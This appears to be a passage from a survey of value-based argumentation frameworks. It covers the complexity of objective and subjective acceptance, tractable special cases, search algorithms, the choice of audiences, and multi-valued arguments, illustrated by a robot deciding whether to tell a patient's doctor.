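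For objective acceptance, Dunne and Bench-Capon add one more argument, *test*, whose only attacker is Φ. Because both arguments serve con, the attack succeeds under every ordering, so an audience accepts *test* exactly when it rejects Φ. Every audience therefore accepts *test* if and only if no audience accepts Φ, that is, if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. In the example, audiences accept *test* under all six orderings. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is coNP-complete, so deciding objective acceptance is too.

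The same construction gives the complexity of the other two classes. Indefensibility is coNP-complete, because an argument is indefensible exactly when it is not subjectively accepted. Deciding whether an argument is accepted under some orderings but not others is NP-complete. A "yes" can be verified with two orderings, one under which the argument is accepted and one under which it is rejected. For Φ, the question is equivalent to satisfiability, because any audience that ranks con first accepts the clause arguments and so rejects Φ. Dunne and Bench-Capon show that it is harder still to decide whether an argument's acceptance depends on one particular preference.

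In Dung's frameworks, which have no values, deciding whether any preferred extension contains a given argument is NP-complete. Adding values and fixing a total ordering of them makes the question easy, but considering all the orderings makes it hard again.

### Simple patterns of attack do not help

A completeness result concerns the worst case, and many NP-complete problems are easy on inputs with a special structure. Several such structures are known for argumentation without values. For instance, if the attacks contain no cycles, EXTEND determines whether each argument is accepted.

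Most of this no longer holds when arguments have values. Dunne, in *Computational Properties of Argument Systems Satisfying Graph-theoretic Constraints* (2007), proved that both tests remain as hard as in the general case even when the attacks form a binary tree, in which no argument has more than two attackers and no chain of attacks branches and rejoins.

His proof replaces each variable's cycle with separate copies, one for each place where the variable occurs. For "z and not z", one branch of the tree has a neg argument that attacks a pos argument, which attacks *C1*. The other branch has a pos argument that attacks a neg argument, which attacks *C2*. If pos ranks above neg, the audience rejects *C1* and accepts *C2*, and the reverse ranking does the opposite. There are again seven arguments, but no cycle. No attack connects the two branches before they meet at Φ, but a single preference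 between pos and neg controls both because they share these values, a connection that the tree of attacks doesn't show.

Dunne also showed that the problem stays NP-complete on binary trees in which at most three arguments share any value. It remains NP-complete even when there are few values relative to arguments, for example when the number of values is at most the tenth root of the number of arguments. To prove this, he makes many copies of one tree, reusing its values, so that only the number of arguments grows. But the number of values in such a class still has no upper limit. A framework with ten values would need at least ten billion arguments to belong to the tenth-root class, so the result has little bearing on real disputes with ten values.

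The tests become trivial when no argument attacks another of the same value, a restriction that Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson consider in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation* (2012). Every audience then accepts all the arguments that serve its highest-ranked value. Each attacked argument is therefore accepted by some audiences but not all, since those that rank its value first accept it and those that rank an attacker's value first reject it. If single-value cycles are excluded, frameworks in which every attack is mutual also meet this restriction, because two arguments of the same value that attacked each other would form such a cycle.

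Dunne conjectured that the tests would also be fast if a framework had only a limited number of attacks between arguments of the same value, or if at most two arguments shared each value. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011) disproved both conjectures in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*. They showed that the tests are as hard as in the general case even for frameworks with at most two arguments per value, only one same-value attack and no cycles of attacks. That one attack can make a test as hard as 3-SAT, although the answer is immediate in frameworks with no same-value attacks.

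### Two arguments for each value

Their proof also shows that the difficulty can be avoided when at most two arguments share each value, because one can then look for an accepting ordering by building it from the bottom up. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over a city development, in which sustainability, economics and traffic each have two arguments.

Suppose we want an ordering that accepts a certain sustainability argument. The other sustainability argument attacks it, and no ranking can stop that attack, so something must defeat the attacker. Only an economic argument attacks that attacker, so economics must rank above sustainability. But the other economic argument, whose only attacker is a traffic argument, attacks this defender, so traffic must rank above economics. Nothing attacks the traffic argument, so the search ends with the ordering traffic > economics > sustainability.

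Kim and colleagues call the resulting sequence of arguments a certifying path, and they prove that an argument is subjectively accepted if and only if it has one. Each new defender must attack the last objection. It must not attack any argument chosen earlier, because the defender's value ranks higher and the attack would succeed. The search continues as long as the other argument with the defender's value attacks an argument on the path and the defender does not attack that other argument.

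The running case has at most two arguments per value, so the method applies. *t* and *s* are each the only argument for their value, so each is a complete path by itself. *c* is also a complete path by itself, because it attacks *d*, the other argument that serves autonomy. *d* is indefensible and has no certifying path, because nothing attacks *c*.

The search is hard in general because a later choice may not attack an earlier one. A defender chosen near the start may rule out the only defender available near the end, so the search has to account for the whole path. In Kim and colleagues' translation of 3-SAT, the path goes through the clauses in order and picks a literal from each. The argument for a literal attacks the argument for the opposite literal in any earlier clause, so finding a path amounts to satisfying the formula.

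The difficulty disappears if the framework is bipartite, meaning that its arguments divide into two camps and no argument attacks a member of its own camp. All the defenders on a path belong to the same camp as the argument they defend, so they cannot attack one another. The search then only has to find a route from one value to another, without keeping track of earlier choices. Kim and colleagues give an algorithm that tries each value at the top of the ordering, removes the values whose arguments would be threatened by a rival argument with the top value, and looks for a route through the rest. Its running time grows at most as the square of the number of values times the size of the framework.

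The running case is bipartite. The arguments *t* and *c* favour telling the doctor, *s* and *d* favour silence, and no argument attacks one on its own side. Many two-sided debates have this structure, but few have at most two arguments per value.

Kim and colleagues' test for objective acceptance relies on their first test. An argument is objectively accepted if and only if no attacker shares its value and, once every argument with that value is removed, no attacker is subjectively accepted. In Hal's case, only *owner* attacks *need*. Without the two arguments about life, *replace* defeats *owner* under every ordering, so *need* is objectively accepted. In the running case, once *t* is removed, *s* is accepted under the ordering that puts privacy first, so *t* is not objectively accepted.

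### Counting shared values as links

The trouble with trees may be that the attack graph leaves out shared values. Kim and colleagues define a graph that includes them, linking two arguments if either attacks the other or if both have the same value. Both tests take linear time when this graph has bounded treewidth.

Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is defined by covering the graph with overlapping groups of points, which are arranged as a tree. Every link must lie inside some group, and the groups containing any given point must be connected in the tree of groups. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, using the cover whose largest group is as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1. When all the groups are small, an algorithm can process them one at a time, storing only information about the points in the current group.

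Kim and colleagues rely on a theorem of Bruno Courcelle's instead of writing such an algorithm by hand. He proved that any property expressible in a certain logic can be tested in linear time on graphs of bounded treewidth. The logic cannot directly express "for some total ordering", so they consider only pairs of values with an attack between them, choose which value in each pair ranks higher, and require that the choices never form a cycle. Any such set of choices extends to a total ordering, and no other preference affects which attacks succeed. This proves that a linear-time algorithm exists, but the resulting algorithm is generic, and Kim and colleagues describe it as a basis for more practical ones.

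The restriction excludes the disputes that Bench-Capon had in mind, in which many arguments share each value. If ten arguments share a value, all ten are linked to one another, so the treewidth is at least nine.

### Trees of values

In *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* (2010), Dunne drew a graph whose points are values, with an arrow from one value to another if some argument serving the first attacks some argument serving the second. He showed that most orderings of the values are redundant if this graph is a tree when you ignore the direction of the arrows.

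To test an argument, one starts from its value and works back along the arrows. If the audience prefers the argument's value to a value that attacks it, all attacks from that value fail, and everything further back along that branch no longer affects the result. So one needs to know only where each branch is first cut off.

In one of Dunne's examples with six values, arrows run to the argument's own value from three others. Two of these have no arrows running to them, so each gives two cases, depending on whether the audience cuts it off. The third has a chain of two more values behind it. The audience may cut that branch at any of three places or not at all, which gives four cases. This leaves 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 cases to check instead of 720 orderings of the six values.

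For a tree of k values, the number of cases is at most 2^(k−1), and it reaches that limit when every other value attacks the argument's own value directly. If the values form a single chain, the number grows only as the square of k. Dunne obtained polynomial time for any tree of values with limited branching.

The improvement does not extend far beyond trees. In the framework that Dunne had used for binary trees of arguments, arguments with each variable's pos and neg values attack each other, and both attack arguments with the value con. The graph of values therefore consists of triangles that meet at con, and its treewidth is 2. Both tests are already as hard at treewidth 2 as they are in general. The three values of the running case also form a triangle, so Dunne's method does not apply to it. Dunne had also left open the case where the graph of values is bipartite, and Kim and colleagues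 later proved that the tests remain hard there.

### Few values

None of these restrictions is needed when the number of values, k, is small, because one can run EXTEND once for each of the k! orderings. The times below assume a computer that evaluates a million orderings a second.

| Values | Orderings | Cases at most, if the values form a tree | Time to try every ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 6 microseconds |
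| 5 | 120 | 16 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 4 seconds |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 16,384 | 15 days |
| 20 | 2.4 quintillion | 524,288 | 77,000 years |

The factorial depends only on the number of values. Doubling the number of arguments and attacks only doubles the time for each run, so a dispute with five values and thousands of arguments is easy. The hard cases in the proofs have many more values. For example, a formula with 50 variables becomes a framework with 101 values.

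The number of values the method can handle depends partly on how long people are willing to wait. Kim and colleagues call it impractical at ten, which seems too strict for a question people ask once per dispute. Dunne puts the limit at about fifteen and says some natural settings have that many values, though he does not name one. If Bench-Capon is right that practical disputes usually involve a handful of values, the completeness theorems will rarely matter in practice.

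### Searching without trying every ordering

For disputes with more values, a program can group orderings together and stop early. Nofal and colleagues built one that starts from the argument in question and traces back through its attackers, ending a branch when it returns to a value it had already left. The program then ranks one value first and works out what follows. Often this is enough to determine whether the audience accepts the argument. If not, the program tries an order among the remaining values too. It stops as soon as it has found one ordering under which the audience accepts the argument and another under which the audience rejects it.

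In 2012 they compared this program with the exhaustive method on 9,844 random frameworks of up to 20 arguments. The table gives the average number of orderings per framework. For this program, one "ordering" may be partial and stand for many total orderings.

| Values | Orderings tried, exhaustive | Orderings tried, new program | Time, exhaustive | Time, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.66 | 0.03 ms | 0.04 ms |
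| 5 | 120 | 3.83 | 7 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 7 | 5,040 | 5.12 | 221 ms | 11 ms |
| 9 | 362,880 | 5.92 | 45.7 seconds | 103 ms |

In a separate experiment with 30 arguments, frameworks with 15 values needed 83 orderings on average, out of 1.3 trillion.

These figures are encouraging, but the program's time still roughly tripled with each value added between seven and nine, and Nofal and colleagues concede that its average time may grow exponentially. Its worst case is no better than exhaustive search. Testing on random frameworks may also make the program look faster than it is. An argument accepted under only some orderings is quick to classify, because the program needs to find just one ordering that accepts it and one that rejects it. To classify an argument as objectively accepted or indefensible, the program must rule out every exception. The published averages do not separate these classes,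 so they do not show how long it takes to confirm that an argument is objectively accepted.

Another approach, from Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions*, reverses the proof of hardness by turning a framework into a formula. A SAT solver then searches for an assignment that satisfies the formula. The formula has one variable for each argument, which is true if the audience accepts it, and one for each ordered pair of values, which is true if the audience prefers the first to the second. Its clauses require the preferences to form a total ordering and the accepted arguments to be conflict-free and to defend themselves. To test objective acceptance, Dunne adds a copy of the argument, with the same value, and has the original attack the copy. The original is objectively accepted exactly when the copy is accepted under no ordering, as with Φ and *test*.

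A framework with n arguments and m values needs n + m² variables, plus one for each attack to put the formula in the input form most solvers use. The running case needs 4 + 9 + 5 = 18 variables. Requiring preferences to be transitive takes about m³ clauses, or 8,000 for 20 values. That is far more manageable than the 2.4 quintillion possible orderings of those values, though Dunne worried about the cubic growth. The formula may still be hard to solve, since translating a problem into 3-SAT does not make it easier in the worst case.

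### Few audiences

Dunne and Bench-Capon gave another reason not to be discouraged by their theorems: people use these frameworks for a particular legal case or political decision, and in such settings "even where the values are many the audiences are few". If only the patient, the doctor and the hospital have a say about the robot, and each has a settled ranking of the values, three runs of EXTEND show which arguments all of them accept, however many values there are.

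This is correct when the rankings are known and complete. Dunne and Bench-Capon acknowledge that the rankings are often unknown at the start, and that much of the discussion then serves to reveal them. Finding them need not take much computation, since one can recover an ordering in polynomial time from the full set of arguments that someone accepts.

Testing even a single audience can be as hard as the general problem if enough of its ranking is unknown. If we know only which of a person's ten values comes first, 362,880 orderings remain possible. In the construction from 3-SAT, deciding whether an audience might accept Φ is still NP-complete when we know only that it ranks con last. This is because whenever the formula is satisfiable, some audience that ranks con last accepts Φ.

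The reply also doesn't help anyone who needs an answer before knowing who the audience will be. A hospital that sets a disclosure rule for the robot in advance cannot list its future patients' rankings, so it has to check every ordering a patient might hold. Having few values then keeps the work manageable more reliably than having few audiences. If health, privacy and autonomy are the only values and the arguments stay the same, six runs cover every patient who ranks all three.

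## Choosing which value orderings to count

A hospital may doubt that it should count all six orderings of health, privacy and autonomy. "Every audience" can mean every mathematically possible ordering, every ordering a reasonable person could hold, or only the orderings of the people involved. Atkinson and Bench-Capon leave this open in their survey by allowing a framework's set of audiences to contain all the orderings or "only a selection". The choice can change an argument's class even when the arguments and attacks stay the same.

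### Fixing some preferences in advance

Bench-Capon and colleagues restrict the set of value orderings by fixing some preferences, R, and counting every total ordering that respects them. An argument's class depends only on these orderings. If R is empty, every ordering counts. They call this the universal audience, a phrase Perelman used for a different idea. When R leaves a pair of values unranked, the test covers both rankings rather than treating the values as incomparable.

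Suppose the hospital decides that autonomy ranks above privacy. Three orderings remain, H > A > P, A > H > P and A > P > H, and the extension for each is {*c*, *t*}. So the argument for telling the doctor, *t*, becomes objectively accepted, and the argument for silence, *s*, indefensible.

| Fixed preferences | Orderings left | *t* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Accepted by some only | Accepted by some only |
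| A above P | 3 | Objectively accepted | Indefensible |
| H above P | 3 | Objectively accepted | Indefensible |
| A above H | 3 | Accepted by some only | Accepted by some only |
| P above both H and A | 2 | Indefensible | Objectively accepted |

Ranking A above P settles both arguments because *c*'s attack on *s* then succeeds under every ordering that counts. Since *c* also defeats *d*, *t* has no attackers left.

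Removing orderings can increase the number of objectively accepted arguments and reduce the number of subjectively accepted ones, but never the reverse. If *c* is accepted under all six orderings and *d* under none, the same holds for any selection of them, so only *t* and *s* can change class.

Some restrictions cannot be expressed as fixed preferences. The restriction "privacy does not come first" leaves four orderings that have no preference in common, so one has to list them. Bench-Capon and colleagues use such a list in a longer version of Hal's case, which treats Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth as separate values. Of the many possible rankings, they count five audiences that they call plausible. One of these ranks the two lives equally and the two people's wealth equally.

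The stated assumption is that everyone prefers life to wealth, yet the list of plausible audiences includes a selfish one that ranks Hal's wealth above Carla's life and a self-sacrificing one that ranks Carla's wealth above Hal's life. If both people have money, every audience that ranks both lives above both people's wealth accepts that Hal should take the insulin and compensate Carla. The selfish and self-sacrificing audiences do not, so the plausible audiences disagree. They would all agree if the list followed the stated assumption.

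### Facts that every audience ranks first

The least controversial reason to exclude some orderings is that nobody may reject a fact because of what they value. In Bench-Capon's version of Hal's case, someone objects that taking the insulin endangers Carla. If Carla has plenty of insulin, that objection fails, however much the objector cares about life. Bench-Capon therefore gives factual arguments the value of fact and counts an ordering as reasonable only if it ranks fact first, since ranking it lower would be wishful thinking. Adding fact to the three values of the running case would give 24 orderings, but only six of them rank fact first.

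Facts can also be uncertain. Suppose the hospital has a form recording the patient's agreement, but a relative says someone else signed it. Let *f* be the argument that the signature is genuine and *g* the argument that it is forged. They attack each other, and *g* also attacks *c*. Both serve fact, so each ordering has two preferred extensions.

| Value ranked next after fact | Extension if the signature is genuine | Extension if it is forged |
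|---|---|---|
| Privacy | {*f*, *c*, *s*} | {*g*, *d*, *s*} |
| Health | {*f*, *c*, *t*} | {*g*, *d*, *t*} |
| Autonomy | {*f*, *c*, *t*} | {*g*, *d*, *s*} |

Bench-Capon distinguishes four ways in which an argument can be acceptable when facts are uncertain:

- It is objectively acceptable sceptically if it belongs to every extension for every ordering. None of the six arguments qualifies.
- It is objectively acceptable credulously if, on some one view of the facts, every ordering accepts it. This holds for *c* if the signature is genuine and for *d* if it is forged.
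- It is subjectively acceptable sceptically if some ordering accepts it whatever the facts are. This holds for *t* when health comes next after fact, and for *s* when privacy does.
- It is subjectively acceptable credulously if some ordering accepts it on some view of the facts. All six arguments qualify.

According to Bench-Capon, only an argument in the top class can persuade a determined opponent, because the opponent may choose both the ranking of values and the version of the facts. He advises settling the facts before arguing about values. In this case, checking the signature changes what the robot does only for audiences that rank autonomy just below fact. Other audiences reach the same decision either way, although the reasons they can give for it change.

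### Keeping facts out of the ranking

In *Uniform Argumentation Frameworks*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Dunne object to treating truth as a value. They think that ranking truth alongside health or privacy "softens the constraint of truth", because beliefs should fit the world, whereas actions are meant to change it. Their uniform frameworks contain some arguments with values and some without. An attack can fail only if both arguments have values and the audience prefers the target's value.

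This does not obviously make the constraint any harder. A factual argument's attack on a value-based one succeeds under both methods. A value-based argument's attack on a factual one always fails if fact ranks first, but always succeeds in a uniform framework. Atkinson and colleagues want to allow for cases where desires limit what can be true, as when a person who refuses to fly cannot be in Vienna within a day. But whoever draws up a uniform framework then has to leave out attacks based on wishful thinking, which the older method blocks automatically.

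The clearer gain is a distinction that Bench-Capon's four classes do not make. Atkinson and colleagues illustrate it with economic policy, where a government can set interest rates but cannot control the price of oil. A single ranking of values may support a policy at every oil price, in which case the government can adopt the policy and keep it. In other cases, some ranking supports the policy at each oil price, but the ranking differs from price to price, so the government has to keep adapting.

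They define eight statuses by combining "some" or "every" ordering with "some" or "every" extension, in either order. Only six are distinct, because the order makes no difference when both are "some" or both are "every". Their formula for the status that requires adapting is looser than their explanation of it. The argument *d* satisfies the formula, yet it is not accepted under any ordering if the signature is genuine.

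The extra expressive power makes some tests harder. Arguments without values can form cycles that no value ordering breaks, so a single total ordering may have many extensions. Atkinson and colleagues prove that deciding whether some ordering accepts an argument in all its extensions is complete for the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes whose first level consists of NP and coNP. Computer scientists believe that each level contains harder problems than the one below.

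### Law, participants and psychology

Law can supply value preferences that the parties do not choose themselves. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe legal reasoning systems that derive these preferences from precedents and apply them to new cases. The preferences depend on place and time. In the 1970s, for example, attitudes to the death penalty were very different in Georgia and Minnesota. They also rarely settle every disagreement. Almost a fifth of the US Supreme Court's decisions between 2000 and 2018 were five to four, although all nine judges were applying the same law.

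*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) fixes a ranking according to "what courts typically prioritize in disputes". In its example, a bank and a customer disagree about an unauthorised payment. Customer protection ranks first because the bank must refund the customer at once, even if it met all its legal requirements. The paper describes it as interesting that the ranking shows which party is preferred before anyone has considered all the arguments. This is a reason to distrust the ranking, because it is based on a rule about who gets the money and is then used to explain why the customer wins.

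A professional code raises the same difficulty. Suppose the hospital's code allows staff to tell the doctor whatever a patient has agreed to share. The hospital could represent this by ranking autonomy above privacy, but ranking health above privacy would also make *t* objectively accepted. The code does not determine which preference to fix, and the two preferences could lead to different results in another case.

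If the relevant people are known, one can count only their orderings. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) does this by treating each agent's complete ranking as an audience. Often, though, people have settled only part of their ranking. Suppose the doctor is sure only that health ranks above privacy, and the patient only that privacy ranks above health. No ordering respects both preferences, but *t* is accepted under every ordering open to the doctor and under A > P > H, which is open to the patient. Bench-Capon and colleagues say that two such people have grounds for agreement over *t*. The two are at issue over *s*, which the patient might accept and the doctor cannot.

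Counting participants also requires a rule about who they are. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) count the people whom an action affects. Their framework is meant for settings such as a home where a robot must decide whether to disclose sensitive information. It follows the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who holds that an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each objection must come from a single affected person, on their own behalf, and anyone in the same position must be able to raise it. These conditions apply to objections rather than to rankings of values, but they give a reason to count the patient even if only the doctor and the hospital's managers attend the meeting.

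Psychology has so far done more to supply values than to establish limits on how people rank them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention work that takes its values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values or Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Even if a survey found that nobody in its sample put privacy first, that ranking could still be reasonable, and the next patient might hold it.

### Vetoes and manufactured unanimity

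There is a strong case for limiting which orderings count, because otherwise an ordering that nobody holds can prevent an argument from being objectively accepted. Suppose someone objects that telling the doctor creates paperwork, and assigns this objection the value of convenience. If nothing attacks the objection, it defeats *t* for any audience that ranks convenience above health. *t* is then no longer objectively accepted, even if the hospital has fixed autonomy above privacy. Anyone who can add a trivial value to the framework can prevent the objective acceptance of almost any proposal in the same way.

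But whoever sets the limits can also produce unanimity by excluding the orderings that disagree. If an argument is accepted under even one ordering, counting only that ordering makes the argument objectively accepted. A hospital that wants the robot to tell the doctor needs to fix one preference, either A above P or H above P, while a hospital that wants the robot to stay silent needs to fix two, P above A and P above H. In either case, the hospital can truthfully report that every audience it considered agreed.

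Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Choosing the Lens*, study a related kind of manipulation. They imagine the sponsor of a change to a software service, who cannot alter how performance, reliability and finance reviewers judge it but can influence which reviews take place. In their model, each argument belongs to a perspective, and attacks from an inactive perspective have no effect. The model reverses blocked attacks, as Amgoud and Vesic's approach does. In the paper's example, the target argument has an attacker from its own perspective, and the only argument that can defeat this attacker also attacks the target. The target fails under every ranking of the perspectives when all are active, but it can succeed if its own perspective is inactive.

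Silencing a perspective is more powerful than excluding orderings. Excluding orderings can strengthen the standing of an argument that some audience already accepts, but it cannot make an argument acceptable if no audience accepts it. No restriction on orderings can therefore make *d*, the claim that the patient has chosen secrecy, acceptable. If the hospital treated autonomy as a perspective and silenced it, *c* would lose its attack on *d*. An audience that prefers privacy to health would then accept both *d* and *s*, whether blocked attacks are deleted or reversed.

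Sadowski and Chudziak also consider mandatory perspectives, such as reviews that an institution always holds. They prove that finding a successful manipulation is still NP-complete in general, but this offers little protection when three perspectives give only eight combinations to try. Mandatory perspectives are a better safeguard, and the hospital could apply the same idea to value orderings by agreeing in advance never to exclude the known ranking of anyone affected. If the patient puts privacy first, no permitted restriction would then make *t* objectively accepted.

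### What a designer should record

Some restriction is usually necessary, so the designer should publish it along with the reason for it and the results that change when it is removed. For the robot, the restriction might be "autonomy above privacy", justified by a hospital policy that consent overrides the default of confidentiality. The designer would then report that, without this preference, *t* and *s* are each accepted under only some orderings, while *c* and *d* keep their classes.

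It should also list the excluded orderings and what would have been accepted under each. Here the excluded orderings are P > H > A, P > A > H and H > P > A. Since *t* is accepted under H > P > A anyway, the unanimity depends on excluding the two that put privacy first. A patient who puts privacy first can then see that the policy has overruled their ranking, and can challenge the policy itself.

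## Values that cannot be ranked and arguments that serve several

A patient asked to rank health against privacy may decline because they have not decided or because they think neither value outranks the other. These two cases call for different calculations, which can lead the robot to different actions.

### Undecided or incomparable

If an audience is undecided between two values, it could still come to prefer either one, so one checks every total ordering consistent with its stated preferences. If it holds the two values incomparable, one applies the defeat rule without completing the ordering, and every attack between an argument promoting one value and an argument promoting the other succeeds. Bench-Capon and colleagues define both procedures.

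| Preferences the audience has | If it is undecided about the rest | If it holds the rest incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| None | *t* and *s* each accepted by some orderings only | {*c*, *t*} |
| P above H | *t* and *s* each accepted by some orderings only | {*c*, *t*} |
| P above A | *t* and *s* each accepted by some orderings only | {*c*, *t*} or {*c*, *s*} |
| A above P | *t* objectively accepted, *s* indefensible | {*c*, *t*} |

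An undecided audience with no preferences leaves the robot without an answer. An audience that holds all three values incomparable accepts *t*, because its extension is the same as in the framework without values. The second row is odder because the audience puts privacy above health, yet the robot tells the doctor if the audience holds autonomy incomparable with both.

This is because *c* attacks *s* and *s* does not attack back. For a one-way attack, leaving the two values unranked has the same effect as preferring the attacker's value. So a patient who says that autonomy and privacy can't be compared is treated, as far as this attack goes, like one who puts autonomy first. Only a mutual attack, like the one between *t* and *s*, leaves both arguments tenable. This treatment doesn't fit well with what most people would mean by "incomparable", and a designer should be slow to assume that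 someone who leaves two values unranked considers them incomparable.

An audience that leaves values unranked can also accept fewer arguments than one that ranks them. Every audience that ranks life and property, in either order, accepts *need*, the argument that Hal may take the insulin, but an audience that holds the two values incomparable accepts no argument in his case.

Kaci and van der Torre (2008) say in *Preference-based argumentation* that a partial ordering of values is acceptable partway through the reasoning, but that an audience must complete it when it has to compare arguments. This suits someone who is undecided, but does not help with a patient who has thought about it and still refuses to rank the values.

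Some people leave a gap in their ranking of values because the order depends on the situation. A patient might put privacy first unless a missed dose could kill them. Two recent proposals allow for this, although they apply preferences to arguments rather than values. Bernreiter, Dvořák and Woltran (2022), in *Abstract Argumentation with Conditional Preferences*, give each set of arguments its own preference relation, so what a person prefers can depend on what else they accept. *Abstract Argumentation Framework with Conditional Preferences*, a separate paper with almost the same title, adds rules of the form "a is better than b whenever this condition holds".

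### Arguments that promote more than one value

Every argument so far has had exactly one value, but many real arguments have more. In Kaci and van der Torre's main example, someone wants to watch a football match to discuss it with friends the next day, which promotes both enjoyment and company. Their framework therefore assigns to each value the set of arguments that promote it. An argument may appear in several of these sets, or in none if it serves only to attack other arguments.

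The defeat rule no longer works, because it compares the value of one argument with the value of another. One could go by the highest-ranked value that each argument serves, but Kaci and van der Torre regard such fixes as ad hoc. Instead they read "v is above w" as a claim about two sets of arguments, and distinguish three versions of it:

- Minmax: every argument for v is preferred to every argument for w.
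- Maxmax: at least one argument for v is preferred to every argument for w.
- Minmin: every argument for v is preferred to at least one argument for w.

The names show which arguments the comparison uses. Maxmax, for instance, compares the best argument for v with the best for w. Bench-Capon's framework implicitly uses minmax, which cannot be satisfied if some argument serves both v and w, because that argument would have to be preferred to itself.

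A few statements of this kind are usually compatible with many orderings of the arguments. Kaci and van der Torre select one, in which arguments may share a level. Their optimistic method uses maxmax and puts every argument as high as the statements permit:

1. Put on the top level every argument that serves no value on the losing side of a statement.
2. Set those arguments aside, and drop every statement whose winning value one of them serves.
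3. Repeat with what remains to get the next level down.

The pessimistic method uses minmin and puts every argument as low as possible. It builds the levels from the bottom up, starting with the arguments that serve no value on the winning side of any statement. It then drops each statement whose losing value is served by one of those arguments. Both methods run in polynomial time. Once the levels are fixed, an attack fails if and only if its target is on a higher level than the attacker.

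### Telling the doctor for two reasons

Suppose there is a second reason for *t*, which is that the patient will eventually be unable to make any decisions if the illness goes untreated. Argument *t* now serves both health and autonomy, and the attacks do not change. The audience has said only that it ranks privacy above autonomy.

| Values of *t* | Optimistic levels | Accepted | Pessimistic levels | Accepted |
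|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | *s*, *t* above *c*, *d* | {*c*, *t*} or {*c*, *s*} | *s* above *t*, *c*, *d* | {*c*, *s*} |
| H and A | *s* above *t*, *c*, *d* | {*c*, *s*} | *s* above *t*, *c*, *d* | {*c*, *s*} |

Under the optimistic method, adding autonomy as a second reason for telling the doctor lowers the rank of *t*. When *t* served only health, no statement counted against it, and it shared the top level with *s*. Once *t* also serves autonomy, the statement "privacy above autonomy" counts against it, and it drops from that level. The method ranks arguments highly when no statement mentions them, so serving several values can lower an argument's rank because more statements can count against it.

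If the audience completes its ranking by placing health above privacy, the optimistic method fails, because "privacy above autonomy" requires *s* to beat every autonomy argument, including *t*, while "health above privacy" requires *t*, the only health argument, to beat *s*. The pessimistic method still works, because "privacy above autonomy" then requires only that *s* beat *c* or *d*. It puts *c* and *d* at the bottom, *s* above them and *t* at the top, and the audience accepts {*c*, *t*}.

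For the ranking A > P > H, the pessimistic method fails and the optimistic one works. Of the six total orderings, the optimistic method works for the three that put autonomy above health, and the pessimistic method works for the other three. In all six, the method that works puts *t* where it would be if it served health alone, so its second value has no effect. This is partly because *t* is the only health argument. If there were others, the optimistic method would rank *t* by its lower value and the pessimistic method by its higher one, which is the fix that Kaci and van der Torre called ad hoc.

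When the statements contradict one another, they put all the arguments not yet placed on a single level, so every attack among them succeeds. They say other solutions are possible and leave the matter for further work.

More seriously, both methods fill gaps with preferences nobody has expressed. When *t* serves only health, the pessimistic method puts *s* above *t* because the audience ranks privacy above autonomy, though the audience has never compared privacy with health. Checking the completions would show that *t* is accepted under H > P > A. The choice of method can also change which arguments are accepted. In the football example, three statements about values lead the optimistic method to accept two arguments against watching the match: the viewer has an exam the next day and has already watched too much television. EXTEND applied to the pessimistic levels accepts none of the four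 arguments for or against watching.

Kaci and van der Torre present their approach as a way to find the most likely ordering from default knowledge, and they leave objective and subjective acceptance aside. That aim is reasonable for a system that must guess, but a robot that used the approach to justify keeping silent would be attributing to the patient a preference the patient never stated.

### Values by degree

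One would expect a second value to strengthen an argument, and in a 2024 proposal it does. Baroni, Fellin and colleagues, in *A Vector-Based Extension of Value-Based Argumentation for Public Interest Communication*, give each argument a vector, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 showing how strongly it relies on each value. Each audience has a similar list showing how much each value matters to it. With n values, an argument's impact on an audience is

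> √( (1/n) × the sum, over all values, of (importance × reliance)² )

and an attack succeeds if the attacker's impact is at least as great as the target's.

Suppose an audience gives privacy an importance of 0.8, autonomy 0.7 and health 0.6, and each argument relies fully on the values it serves. Comparing two arguments then only requires summing the squared importances of the values each one serves. *s* serves privacy and scores 0.64, while *t* scores 0.36 if it serves health alone, so the robot keeps silent. If *t* also serves autonomy, it scores 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85. The two less important values together then outweigh privacy, so *t* resists *s* and the robot tells the doctor.

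But the answer now depends on the formula as well as the numbers. If health and autonomy each had an importance of 0.5, the sum of squares for *t* would be 0.5 and *s* would win, whereas adding the importances without squaring would give 1.0 for *t* and 0.8 for *s*, so *t* would win. Baroni and colleagues say that choosing between formulas will require empirical evidence, and that their figures are only illustrative. The approach also cannot represent incomparable values, because any two impacts can be compared.

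One example is a campaign for a greener diet, with 18 arguments, 20 values and two audiences. The environmental argument has the greatest average impact, but when attacks are taken into account, the health argument is the only one of the campaign's three messages that convinces both audiences.

### Conflicts inside an accepted set

All these variants delete attacks that do not succeed. In *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, Amgoud and Vesic (2011) use two arguments to show a well-known drawback of deletion. One argument attacks the other, the target is preferred (perhaps because it promotes a more important value), and nothing attacks the attacker. Deletion leaves no attacks, so both arguments are accepted even though they conflict.

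*Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks* (2014) gives the example of an expert who says that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a three-year-old who says that Stradivari didn't make it. If the expert's argument is preferred, deleting the child's attack leaves both claims accepted. The paper objects to this result because an extension should be a coherent point of view.

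Value-based frameworks can handle this example by assigning both claims the value of fact, since both are factual. The child's attack then succeeds for every audience, so someone who trusts the expert has to supply a further argument, such as that a three-year-old cannot recognise a Stradivarius. This approach depends on the designer labelling arguments carefully. For example, *c* contradicts *d* about what the patient wants, and no audience accepts both, because both serve autonomy. If the designer had labelled *d* with privacy, an audience that ranked privacy above autonomy would accept both. The "even though" reading can explain accepting both arguments when one value gives way to another, but not when the arguments contradict each other.

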